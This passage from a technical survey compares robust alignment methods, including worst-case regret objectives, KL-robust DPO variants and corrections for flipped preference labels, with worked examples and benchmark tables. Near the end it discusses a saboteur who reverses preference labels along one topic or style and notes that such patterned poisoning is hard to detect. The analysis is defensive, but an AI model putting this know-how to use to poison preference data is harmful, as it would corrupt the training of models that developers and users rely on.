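where m is the new policy's average learned reward and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of its behaviour from the reference policy's. If the true reward is in the set, this value is also a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference, in standard deviations.

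If a policy raises the learned reward by m = 1 and its χ² divergence from the reference policy is 2, its guaranteed improvement in true reward is 0.46 when the correlation c between the two rewards is 0.9. When c = 0.4, the policy could be 0.52 worse than the reference. The guarantee becomes positive at about c = 0.71. An earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues penalises the whole divergence, whereas subtracting m² here exempts the part needed to raise the learned reward. If the new policy does things the reference policy never did, the correlation doesn't cover them and the possible loss is unlimited.

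Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering. They also tested it on a language task, where a 70-million-parameter model supplied the learned reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. In the traffic task, the learned reward used average speed while the true one used commuting time. Their method had better worst-case values than that of Laidlaw and colleagues, and competitive true rewards. On the language task, a reward-model ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy and had a lower worst-case value. The true rewards are the fairer test because the new method directly optimises the worst-case value.

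In a second version, the adversary can change only the weights on named features, such as speed or acceleration. This restriction gave better worst-case results when the true reward used the same features, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on others. A developer can also see which weights would hurt the policy most. The correlation c is hard to know, so Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.4 for the language task and 0.9 for insulin dosing.

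### Worst-case regret

Worst-case value can also penalise a policy for possibilities that no policy could do anything about. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise the worst-case regret instead, measured against the policy that would have been best under the same reward function. (Minimax regret is a general decision rule that predates machine learning.) For one prompt with estimated rewards $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_n$, the problem is

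$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\|s-\hat r\|_1\le\rho}\Big[\max_i s_i-\sum_i\pi_i s_i\Big].$$

The adversary has a budget ρ, which limits the total change it can make to the rewards of all the responses. The rewards it can choose within this budget form a set, which comes from a Wasserstein set of distributions over reward functions. A policy's value depends on each distribution only through its mean reward, so the set of distributions reduces to a set of mean rewards.

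Under worst-case value, the adversary spends its budget on lowering the reward of the policy's most likely response, which gives $\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\rho\max_i\pi_i$. Under worst-case regret, it does best by raising the reward of a response the policy neglects. Raising response i by ρ increases the best available reward by ρ but the policy's own value by only $\pi_i\rho$, so the worst-case regret is

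$$\max_i\Big[\hat r_i+\rho\,(1-\pi_i)\Big]-\sum_j\pi_j\hat r_j.$$

With estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 1 and a budget of 6, the two criteria choose different policies.

| Probabilities of the three responses | Average learned reward | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 3.00 | −3.00 | 5.00 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 2.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 2.33 | −0.67 | 3.67 |

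Maximising worst-case value gives the uniform policy, which ignores the reward model. Minimising worst-case regret gives (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), which spreads probability across the responses but gives more to those that score higher.

The regret solution follows a water-filling rule. Every response except the top one gets probability $(\hat r_i-t)/\rho$ if its reward is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise. The top response gets the rest. In the example t is 0, so the second response gets 2/6 and the third gets 1/6. With a budget of 2, t is 1.5 and the policy is (3/4, 1/4, 0), while maximising worst-case value gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). As the budget grows, the regret policy approaches uniform but never reaches it if the rewards differ, whereas the worst-case-value policy becomes exactly uniform once the budget exceeds 3.

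Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy. This shows that regret is less pessimistic, but it is limited evidence of robustness, because always giving the top-ranked response would earn even more when the ranking is right. A wrong ranking can reverse the result. Suppose the true rewards are 1, 2 and 3, which differ from the reward model's values by a total of 4 and so are within the budget. The uniform policy then earns 2.00, the regret policy 1.67 and the top-response policy 1.00. The regret policy is a compromise that does well if the ranking is informative but imperfect.

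A second argument concerns data coverage. The bound for worst-case value depends on how much the best policy relies on responses with little data, whereas the bound for regret depends on how much the best policy differs from rival policies on those responses. If the best policy and its serious rivals all use a poorly covered response about equally often, uncertainty about that response's reward hardly affects the choice between them.

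### From the formula to training

A language model has too many possible responses for water-filling, so Wang and colleagues turn the regret objective into a bonus within GRPO. Let $\hat r_k$ be the learned reward of response k in a prompt's group and $p_k$ its share of the group's total probability. Each response receives a bonus proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\frac{\hat r_k-\rho\,p_k}{\tau}\Big),$$

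where the temperature τ controls how evenly the bonus is spread. GRPO then standardises the rewards, bonuses included, as usual. The extra computation is negligible, because the system already has the probabilities and scores.

The bonus goes mainly to responses with high scores and low probabilities. As a response becomes more likely, its bonus shrinks and other responses receive more, which makes it harder for one false score to concentrate the policy on a single response. The bonus does not identify overestimated rewards, because the responses it favours are also those whose scores are most likely to be wrong. In a simpler "hard" version, the whole bonus goes to the response with the highest $\hat r_k-\rho\,p_k$.

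The budget ρ can also grow during training. Reward errors tend to be larger for responses unlike those of the initial policy, so Wang and colleagues increase ρ as the trained policy's KL divergence from the initial policy grows. They add no KL penalty to the objective.

### What one benchmark can support

They tested the method on prompts from HH-RLHF with the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The learned reward came from a model with 184 million parameters. A larger reward model served as the evaluator, and its scores were never used to update a policy. Each run had 300 updates, with 16 responses per prompt and at most 128 tokens per response, and every method ran with five random seeds. The table gives the evaluator's highest average score on 512 held-out prompts, as a gain over the initial policy, and the gain in learned reward at the same point.

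| Method | Peak evaluator gain | Learned-reward gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Regret, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value (DRO) | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The full regret method did best, and DRO did worse than training with no protection at all. This fits the theory's prediction that optimising worst-case value can be too cautious. The results are weaker evidence that regret itself caused the improvement over GRPO, because the hard version, the most direct translation of the regret objective, scored below both GRPO and PPO. In ablations, Wang and colleagues found that the smooth bonus and the growing budget both helped. DRO ran with a fixed budget, so the difference between 1.43 and 0.79 reflects more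 than the choice between regret and value. The comparison would be cleaner if DRO also had a growing budget and a comparable smoothing step.

The baselines may also have performed worse than they would in ordinary use. None of the methods had a KL penalty, which developers commonly add to PPO and GRPO to limit over-optimisation. The ensembles combined five small reward models with different architectures from the main one, so their lower scores could partly come from weaker rewards. Peak scores can overstate how well every method would perform in practice, since finding the peak requires an evaluator that a developer may not have.

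The evaluator was not fully independent either. The researchers used its scores to label the 20,000 comparisons for fine-tuning the learned reward model, and they also used it to tune their method's settings. It was trained on HH-RLHF, so if its training labels favoured some irrelevant quality, responses with that quality would score higher on the benchmark. The researchers also did not corrupt a known share of the labels, so the results do not show how the methods compare as ε rises.

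Wang and colleagues tested three reward models of different quality, using the same small policy, prompts and evaluator. The reward model in the main test agreed with the evaluator on 85.7% of 5,000 pairs of responses. A version without the fine-tuning agreed on 73.6%, and over-optimisation was more severe. With a larger reward model that agreed on 95.2%, the methods finished with similar results, so robustness added little.

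## Direct preference optimisation with worst-case and best-case weights

DPO has no separate reward model to inspect or correct first, so a false label affects the policy directly. Several variants of DPO address this by changing how much each comparison counts. KLDPO and Dr. DPO are both based on distributions of comparisons within a small KL divergence of the data, but KLDPO gives more weight to comparisons that the policy fits badly, while Dr. DPO gives them less.

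### Opposite weights from one set

For comparison i, let $m_i$ be the margin, which is β times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss is then $\ell_i=-\log\sigma(m_i)$. KLDPO comes from Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, and minimises the average loss under the worst distribution Q in the set. Dr. DPO comes from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, who define it by

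$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\log\sigma(m)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\le\rho.$$

Dr. DPO is a min-min problem, the best-case formulation described earlier for past corruption, although the Dr. DPO paper calls the solution a worst case. The term log σ(m) is the log-likelihood of the recorded label, or minus the loss, so choosing the Q with the highest likelihood minimises the loss. Training then adjusts the policy to lower this loss further.

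In practice, both methods fix a temperature instead of a radius, so that Q pays a constant price per unit of divergence. The two objectives are then

$$\max_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\big\}=\tau\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\qquad\text{(KLDPO)},$$

$$\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]+\beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P_n)\big\}=-\beta'\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\qquad\text{(Dr. DPO)}.$$

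Wu and colleagues minimise the right-hand side for Dr. DPO, which is the formula for the effective reward in the previous section with losses in place of rewards. The formula gives more weight to low values, which makes it pessimistic when applied to rewards but optimistic when applied to losses.

KLDPO therefore weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, and Dr. DPO in proportion to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. The table shows the weights each method gives to two comparisons with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, with both temperatures set to 1 and the weights scaled to average 1.

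| Method | Weight on loss 0.1 | Weight on loss 1.0 | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| KLDPO | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.74 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Under DPO, the comparison with the higher loss already has a gradient with respect to its margin 6.6 times as large as the other's. KLDPO raises this ratio to 16, and Dr. DPO lowers it to 2.7. Wu and colleagues use the same two losses in an example with β′ = 0.1, where the weights become roughly 0 for the higher loss and 2 for the lower. The total loss falls from 1.1 to 0.2, whereas worst-case weights would have raised it.

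The label suggests a guarantee that Dr. DPO cannot give. According to one of the paper's theorems, the loss under a nearby distribution is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. This bound cannot hold for every distribution in the set, because the set includes the data distribution itself. In the example, the average loss under that distribution is 0.55, while the Dr. DPO objective at β′ = 1 is 0.45. The bound can hold for the favourable reweighting that Dr. DPO selects, but it gives little information about the loss for users whose preferences differ unfavourably from the data.

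Wu and colleagues also describe ordinary DPO as a form of DRO, because its KL penalty keeps the policy within a set around the reference policy. Here too there is no adversary, because the policy moves to the distribution of responses with the highest reward. Their finding about β is still useful in practice. When poor examples had damaged the reference policy, a smaller β worked better, since it let the policy move further away. Changing β did not repair the damage from flipped labels.

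### Dr. DPO with flipped labels

To test Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues randomly flipped up to 40% of the training labels in HH-RLHF and trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on the result. Preference accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the trained policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the policy's response over the dataset's preferred response. The table includes rDPO, which corrects for a known flip rate.

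| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 40% flips | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| rDPO | 64.37% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate at every flip rate. Its lead over DPO was already 2.6 points with no labels flipped and grew only to 3.6 points with 40% flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to natural errors in HH-RLHF, which is plausible given the estimates reported earlier. Dr. DPO could also have gained this lead by reducing the influence of comparisons on which people sincerely disagree.

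The win rates are harder to interpret, because Dr. DPO's was five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none. Random flips cannot add information about preferences, so the win rate probably varies a good deal between runs or measures something other than how well the policy learned the labels. At 40% flips, Dr. DPO's policy had a KL divergence of 7.96 from the reference policy, slightly below DPO's 8.32, so its higher win rate was not simply due to moving further from the reference policy.

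### KLDPO and WDPO under changed preferences

Xu and colleagues designed KLDPO for users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. They also proposed WDPO, which uses a Wasserstein set and approximates the worst case with the gradient penalty described earlier.

In a small test with GPT-2, a classifier scored texts for fear and anger. The training labels came from a reward that was 90% fear and 10% anger, and the researchers evaluated each policy on other mixtures. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the weight on anger increased. KLDPO and WDPO were steadier and did better under the larger shifts. In a second test, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned from pairs of quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity. The two robust methods beat DPO on all five scores used for evaluation, three of which were not used in training.

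The largest test used labels from the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt, the language model wrote ten responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the comparison pair. The table gives benchmark scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers did not run WDPO at this size because it required too much compute.

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 |
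|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Difficult mixed tasks (BBH) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Multistep reasoning in stories (MUSR) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Models trained with KLDPO followed instructions much better than those trained with DPO, but scored 8 to 10 points lower on MUSR. The mathematics scores suggest that part of the gain comes from avoiding damage caused by DPO. After DPO, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.03, below the 3-billion-parameter model's 0.08. Without scores for the models before training, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from KLDPO improving the models rather than DPO making them worse.

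The temperatures are also surprisingly low. At τ = 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times the weight. If the code follows the published formula, each update depends almost entirely on the worst-fitting comparison in its batch, which would be dangerous with flipped labels.

### Why the tests favour opposite weights

A high loss has a different meaning in the two sets of experiments. Suppose the policy's margins are right, and it gives a recorded label a probability of only 5%, which is a loss of 3. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone flipped the label are

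$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\times\frac{0.95}{0.05}.$$

If 40% of labels are flipped at random, the surprising label has a 93% chance of being false, so it is sensible to reduce its weight. If only 1% are flipped, that chance falls to 16%, and the label is probably correct.

Xu and colleagues did not flip any preference labels. In the emotion test, anger decided only a small share of the training labels, and a policy that had mostly learned fear would fit those labels badly. KLDPO gave those labels more weight, which helped when anger became more important, whereas Dr. DPO would probably have given them less. In the benchmark test, each label agreed with the reward model that produced it, so a high loss meant that the policy had not yet learned a clear difference in score.

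These experiments show that each weighting can help with the problem it was designed for. They do not compare KLDPO and Dr. DPO directly, or test either one when the training data contain many flipped labels and preferences later change. For that combination, DORO's order of trimming before looking for the worst case seems more promising than either weighting alone.

### How quickly the estimates improve

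Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the parameters of WDPO and KLDPO shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons for the robust methods and four times as many for DPO. Each method's error is measured from the solution it would reach with unlimited data. These solutions differ, so a faster rate does not imply a better policy for users.

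The slower rate comes from the proof, and the method may converge faster in practice. For DPO, the proof bounds the random error in the gradient, which directly limits the error in the parameters. This step is difficult with worst-case weights because they depend on both the data and the policy. Xu and colleagues instead bound the error in the value of the loss, which is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Because the loss curves upwards around its minimum, the squared error in the parameters is at most proportional to the error in the loss, so the parameter error is at most of order $n^{-1/4}$.

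Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, a revision of a 2025 paper, improve the rate with a different loss. Their starting point is REBEL, an existing algorithm that draws two responses to each prompt from the current policy $\pi_t$ and scores them with a reward model. It then fits the change in the policy to the difference in reward:

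$$\ell_t(\theta)=\Big(\frac1\eta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\Big]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

If one response scores 2 higher than the other and η = 0.5, the update is meant to multiply the odds of the better response by e, or about 2.7. The robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst-case average squared error in fitting these score differences over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared set of data distributions.

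Sahu and Wells prove that, with d parameters, the squared error for the Wasserstein and KL sets is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, so the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, as it does for DPO. They assume that rewards and log-probabilities are linear in known features and that each new policy's responses continue to vary enough in every direction. They only conjecture the same rate for the chi-squared set. In the introduction they also claim this rate for WDPO and KLDPO, but in the later discussion they say that this would first require verifying further conditions for the DPO loss.

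Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the earlier proofs for WDPO and KLDPO. Those proofs show that the sample loss is accurate at parameter values fixed in advance, then apply the result to values chosen by training on that same sample. That step requires a bound that holds for all parameter values at once. Sahu and Wells prove such a bound for their own method and show explicitly how it depends on the number of parameters.

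In their version of the emotion test, the robust REBEL methods kept higher rewards under shift than KLDPO and WDPO, and the chi-squared version was the most stable. The comparison changes several things at once, because REBEL uses fresh responses and numerical rewards, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of labels. REBEL assumes that errors in the reward differences average to zero. A reward model that has learned a bias from its annotators violates this assumption, and with a squared loss there is no upper limit on an error's influence.

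### Doubt about each preference

The KL and Wasserstein sets let the adversary change the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider this too cautious, since developers choose the prompts and generate the responses themselves. In their method, DPO-PRO, the ambiguity set covers only the preference probability for each pair of responses. If q is the estimated probability that people prefer $y_1$, the adversary may choose any probability p with

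$$(p-q)^2\le\rho\,q(1-q).$$

In the worst case, $p$ moves as far as possible against the response that the policy currently favours. It therefore equals $q-\sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$ if the policy favours $y_1$ and $q+\sqrt{\rho q(1-q)}$ if the policy favours $y_2$, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Finding this value adds almost no computation to DPO.

At ρ = 0.1, the adversary lowers an estimate of 95% to 88%, which reduces the margin that training aims for from 2.9 to 2.0. It lowers an estimate of 70% to 55%, which reduces the margin from 0.85 to 0.22. For any estimate between about 35% and 65%, the adversary can reverse the majority, so the best margin is zero. DPO-PRO therefore discourages confident choices where the evidence is weak, but unlike KLDPO, it does not shift weight towards the pairs that the model fits worst.

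DPO-PRO needs a preference probability q for each pair, taken from several annotators or from a model's scores. If a pair has a single label, q is 0 or 1, the set contains only that value, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. It would therefore not protect against flipped labels on a dataset such as HH-RLHF unless the developer first softened the labels.

Kim and colleagues tested it with Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. They took preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed each with its opposite to imitate flips. Each cell shows two win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, the first according to that type of reward model and the second according to GPT-4o-mini.

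| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 60% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% / 43.8% | 28.2% / 36.2% | 21.8% / 27.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% / 44.9% | 29.1% / 38.8% | 21.4% / 25.5% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% / 43.2% | 27.8% / 35.2% | 22.0% / 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% / 40.3% | 27.0% / 33.5% | 24.1% / 28.0% |

The paper's table shows Dr. DPO ahead of DPO-PRO on both win rates at 30% flips, although the text says that DPO-PRO beat the other methods on the reward-model measures at every noise level. At 60% flips, the training data reverse every preference, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage. DPO-PRO leads there for this reason, and Dr. DPO does worst because it relies on the majority label.

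In a second test, a Llama model wrote reward functions for a maternal health programme in India. Without flips, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% flips, the figures were 45.0%, 54.8% and 63.9%. Noise raised the win rates of both robust methods a lot, which is odd, and the dataset had only 190 prompts, so this result needs repeating.

### Correcting the average for a known flip rate

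A developer who knows the flip rate can keep the average objective and change the loss instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of doing this. Let $\ell^+$ be the DPO loss on the label as recorded and $\ell^-$ the loss on the opposite label. Conservative DPO (cDPO), an earlier proposal by Eric Mitchell, blends the two, while their own rDPO subtracts one from the other:

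$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell^+ +\varepsilon\,\ell^-,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell^+-\varepsilon\,\ell^-}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The subtraction removes the effect of random flips on average. Let a and b be the DPO losses on the true label and its opposite. With probability 1 − ε, the recorded label is correct and the numerator is (1 − ε)a − εb. With probability ε, the label is flipped and the numerator is (1 − ε)b − εa. In the average, the b terms cancel and the coefficient of a is $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2=1-2\varepsilon$. Dividing the average by this coefficient gives a, the DPO loss on the true label.

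Blending has the opposite effect on the margins. In the earlier example with a true gap of 2 and 20% flips, DPO fits a gap of 0.99, while rDPO fits 2. cDPO softens labels that the flips have already softened, so it aims for a preference of 64% and fits a gap of 0.56. (Fujisawa and colleagues print the cDPO loss with a minus sign, which would make it the same as rDPO apart from a constant factor.)

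Since $\ell^-=\ell^++m$, where m is the margin, the two losses simplify to

$$\mathcal L_{\text{cDPO}}=\ell^++\varepsilon m,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rDPO}}=\ell^+-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

cDPO charges for a large margin and rDPO pays for it. On a single comparison, the rDPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the label is right or wrong. In a simple model this does little harm, because correct and flipped labels pull on the same parameters and the correct ones win. A large network that can fit each label separately could instead become more and more confident in the false ones.

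The correction also needs more data. For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$. Matching DPO on clean labels therefore takes about 2.8 times as many comparisons when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The theory assumes that every label has the same known chance of being flipped, but in practice the researchers tune ε.

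One test of rDPO used film reviews, which a policy based on GPT-2 had to continue in a positive tone. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average score after 1,000 steps was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. Applying the same correction to a reward model raised the score of a policy trained with PPO from 0.78 to 0.94. These tests match the method's assumptions closely. Another test used HH-RLHF, where the errors are natural, with ε set to 10%. For Llama-2 7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting policy was 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO.

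### Labels that lose their influence

Fujisawa and colleagues designed Hölder-DPO to meet their requirement that an implausible label lose its influence. Let p be the probability that the policy's margin gives to the recorded label. In DPO, the label's pull on the margin is 1 − p. Hölder-DPO multiplies this pull by $p^\gamma$, with γ usually set to 2. The table shows the pull for three values of p. It omits factors shared by all comparisons, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

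| Method | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO, τ = 1 | 19 | 1 | 0.11 |
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| rDPO, ε = 20% | 1.28 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| cDPO, ε = 20% | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Fujisawa and colleagues classify Dr. DPO with the methods whose pull never goes to zero. But under Dr. DPO's weights, the pull is proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}(1-p)$, which goes to zero as $p$ does. Their result probably comes from normalising the weights over the flipped comparisons alone, which cancels the reduction. In a dataset where most comparisons are correct, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO should behave more alike than the paper suggests.

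The paper's experiments still favour Hölder-DPO. On OASST1, a multilingual set of conversations, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels and had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with the preferred ones. An 8-billion-parameter Ministral model won 63.1% of the time with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO, 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO. The four methods ranked in the same order with a 12-billion-parameter model.

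Hölder-DPO can also estimate the share of false labels and flag the comparisons most likely to be mislabelled. On a cleaned version of HH-RLHF with added label flips, the estimates and flags were nearly perfect. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was 24% at γ = 2 and 44% at γ = 8. For the original HH-RLHF, the method estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. DPO and Dr. DPO trained without the flagged comparisons did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset.

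The estimate assumes that the right policy would give every flipped label a probability near zero. This fails for close comparisons, since under Bradley–Terry a flipped label on a comparison with a reward gap of 1 still has a probability of 27%. The estimate can also count disagreement as error. Many of the removed comparisons concerned harmful requests that both responses had answered, where it is unclear which response should count as better.

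### A reliability weight for each comparison

Hölder-DPO can ignore a label but not reverse it. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and model the probability of its recorded label as

$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p).$$

At w = 1 the loss is the DPO loss, at w = ½ the label has no effect, and at w = 0 training uses the opposite label. If every comparison had the same weight 1 − ε, the method would match the corrected loss of Wang and colleagues for a uniform flip rate. Here the weights vary between comparisons, and a penalty on −log w keeps most of them at exactly 1. The penalty stops growing once w is small enough, so fully reversing a label adds a finite penalty.

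RW-DPO starts from an ordinary DPO policy and alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. It divides the margins by a robust measure of their spread and lowers a weight only if the policy's preference contradicts the label by more than a chosen cut-off. In the language-model experiments, the cut-off was 0.85. A comparison two units on the wrong side gets a weight of about 0.66 in the first round. With these settings, the weights stay above one half, so the method can reduce a label's influence but does not reverse the label.

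Having a single label per comparison limits how well any such method can detect flipped labels. Luo and colleagues consider a learner who knows the true gap $d$ and believes the label has a 50% chance of being flipped. Even the best test for a flip is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 2% for a gap of 4. To find every flip among 20,000 comparisons, the learner would need gaps of around log 20,000, or 10.

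The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and flipped up to 30% of the labels at random. They then used a reward model to compare each method's responses with those of DPO trained on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two are equally good. PLC-DPO, another method from 2026, uses the margin to estimate whether each comparison is correct, flipped or tied, and mixes the corresponding losses. The researchers gave rDPO and cDPO the true flip rate.

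| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO held steady as the flip rate rose, and the differences between them are within the variation across three runs. Finding the false labels cannot fully explain this stability, because PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped comparisons no more often than chance, and RW-DPO lowered the weights of only about 30% of the flipped comparisons, along with 11% to 13% of the correct ones. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added. Their weights may help partly by preventing the policy from becoming too confident in labels that are hard to fit.

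### Trimming and flips with a pattern

Trimming drops the worst-fitting comparisons, whereas Dr. DPO only reduces their weight. Luo and colleagues tested trimming in simulations with a simple linear model, where they knew which labels were flipped. When they flipped 5% to 10% of the labels, all on comparisons with a gap of at least 3.5, trimming found 94% of the flips, and 95% of the comparisons it dropped were flipped. RW-DPO found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the comparisons it flagged were flipped. A method like Bukharin and colleagues' capped corrections found 99%, but only 19% of the comparisons it flagged were flipped. Deliberate reversals of obvious comparisons are therefore fairly easy to detect, at least when the model has the right form.

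Label flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference were much harder to correct. Averaged over flip rates of 10% to 40%, the preference direction DPO learned was about 34 degrees from the true one. Trimming reduced this to 33 degrees and RW-DPO to 32, while a model trained on the correct labels was 9 degrees away. The false labels in such data are consistent with each other, and the model learns to fit them. RW-DPO's guarantee requires the starting policy to point in roughly the right direction already, and this kind of contamination can prevent that.

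A saboteur could create such a pattern by reversing comparisons on one topic or in one style. The comparison-specific correction in *When Human Preferences Flip*, described earlier, can handle flips that depend on response length or other measured features. Luo and colleagues point out that the correction recovers the true preferences only if its model of the flip rate is correct, so the developer has to know which features the saboteur used.

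## When pessimism is worth its cost

Developers usually have to choose between averaging and worst-case training before they know how the conditions of use will differ from the training data. Statisticians and economists have studied such decisions since the mid-twentieth century. The decision rules they developed can lead to different choices even with only two policies and two possible futures.

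As before, policy A earns 10 on 90% of prompts and 0 on the rest, and policy B earns 8 on every prompt. After release, a new kind of prompt on which A fails may make up 20% of the total.

| Policy | Average reward without the shift | Average reward with the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7.2 |
| B | 8 | 8 |

### When the shift has a probability

If the shift has probability p, A's expected reward is 9 − 1.8p and B's is 8, so B is better only if p is above 1/1.8, or about 56%. Compared with A, B earns 1 less if the shift does not happen and 0.8 more if it does. At p = 10%, choosing B lowers the expected reward by 0.82. The developer only needs to judge whether p is above or below about 56%.

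Training on the average over past data assumes the shift won't happen (p = 0). A developer who thinks it might happen can instead average over the expected future mix of prompts. A fails on 10% of prompts without the shift and on 28% with it, so its expected failure share is 0.1 + 0.18p. Reweighting the data to match that share leads to the right choice without an adversary. At p = 56% the share is 20%, which is where B overtook A in the earlier ambiguity sets with fixed rewards.

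In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers the rule with the lowest average loss optimal if the statistician knows the prior, the probability of each possible state of the world. Later work derived the same rule from conditions on preferences. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) present this derivation for machine-learning researchers in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*. The most important condition is independence, which requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, for any third option C. Together with consistent rankings and a few milder conditions, independence implies that a person chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution.

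Averaging over possible distributions can also produce a regulariser. In one model from Bariletto and colleagues, the learner expects the next record to repeat one of the n observed records with probability n/(α + n), and otherwise to come from a prior guess. For linear regression with squared error and a standard normal guess, minimising the average loss then gives ridge regression with the penalty $(\alpha/n)\|\theta\|^2$. Shrunken coefficients therefore do not show that the learner is pessimistic, because either objective can produce them.

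### Maximin and sets of probabilities

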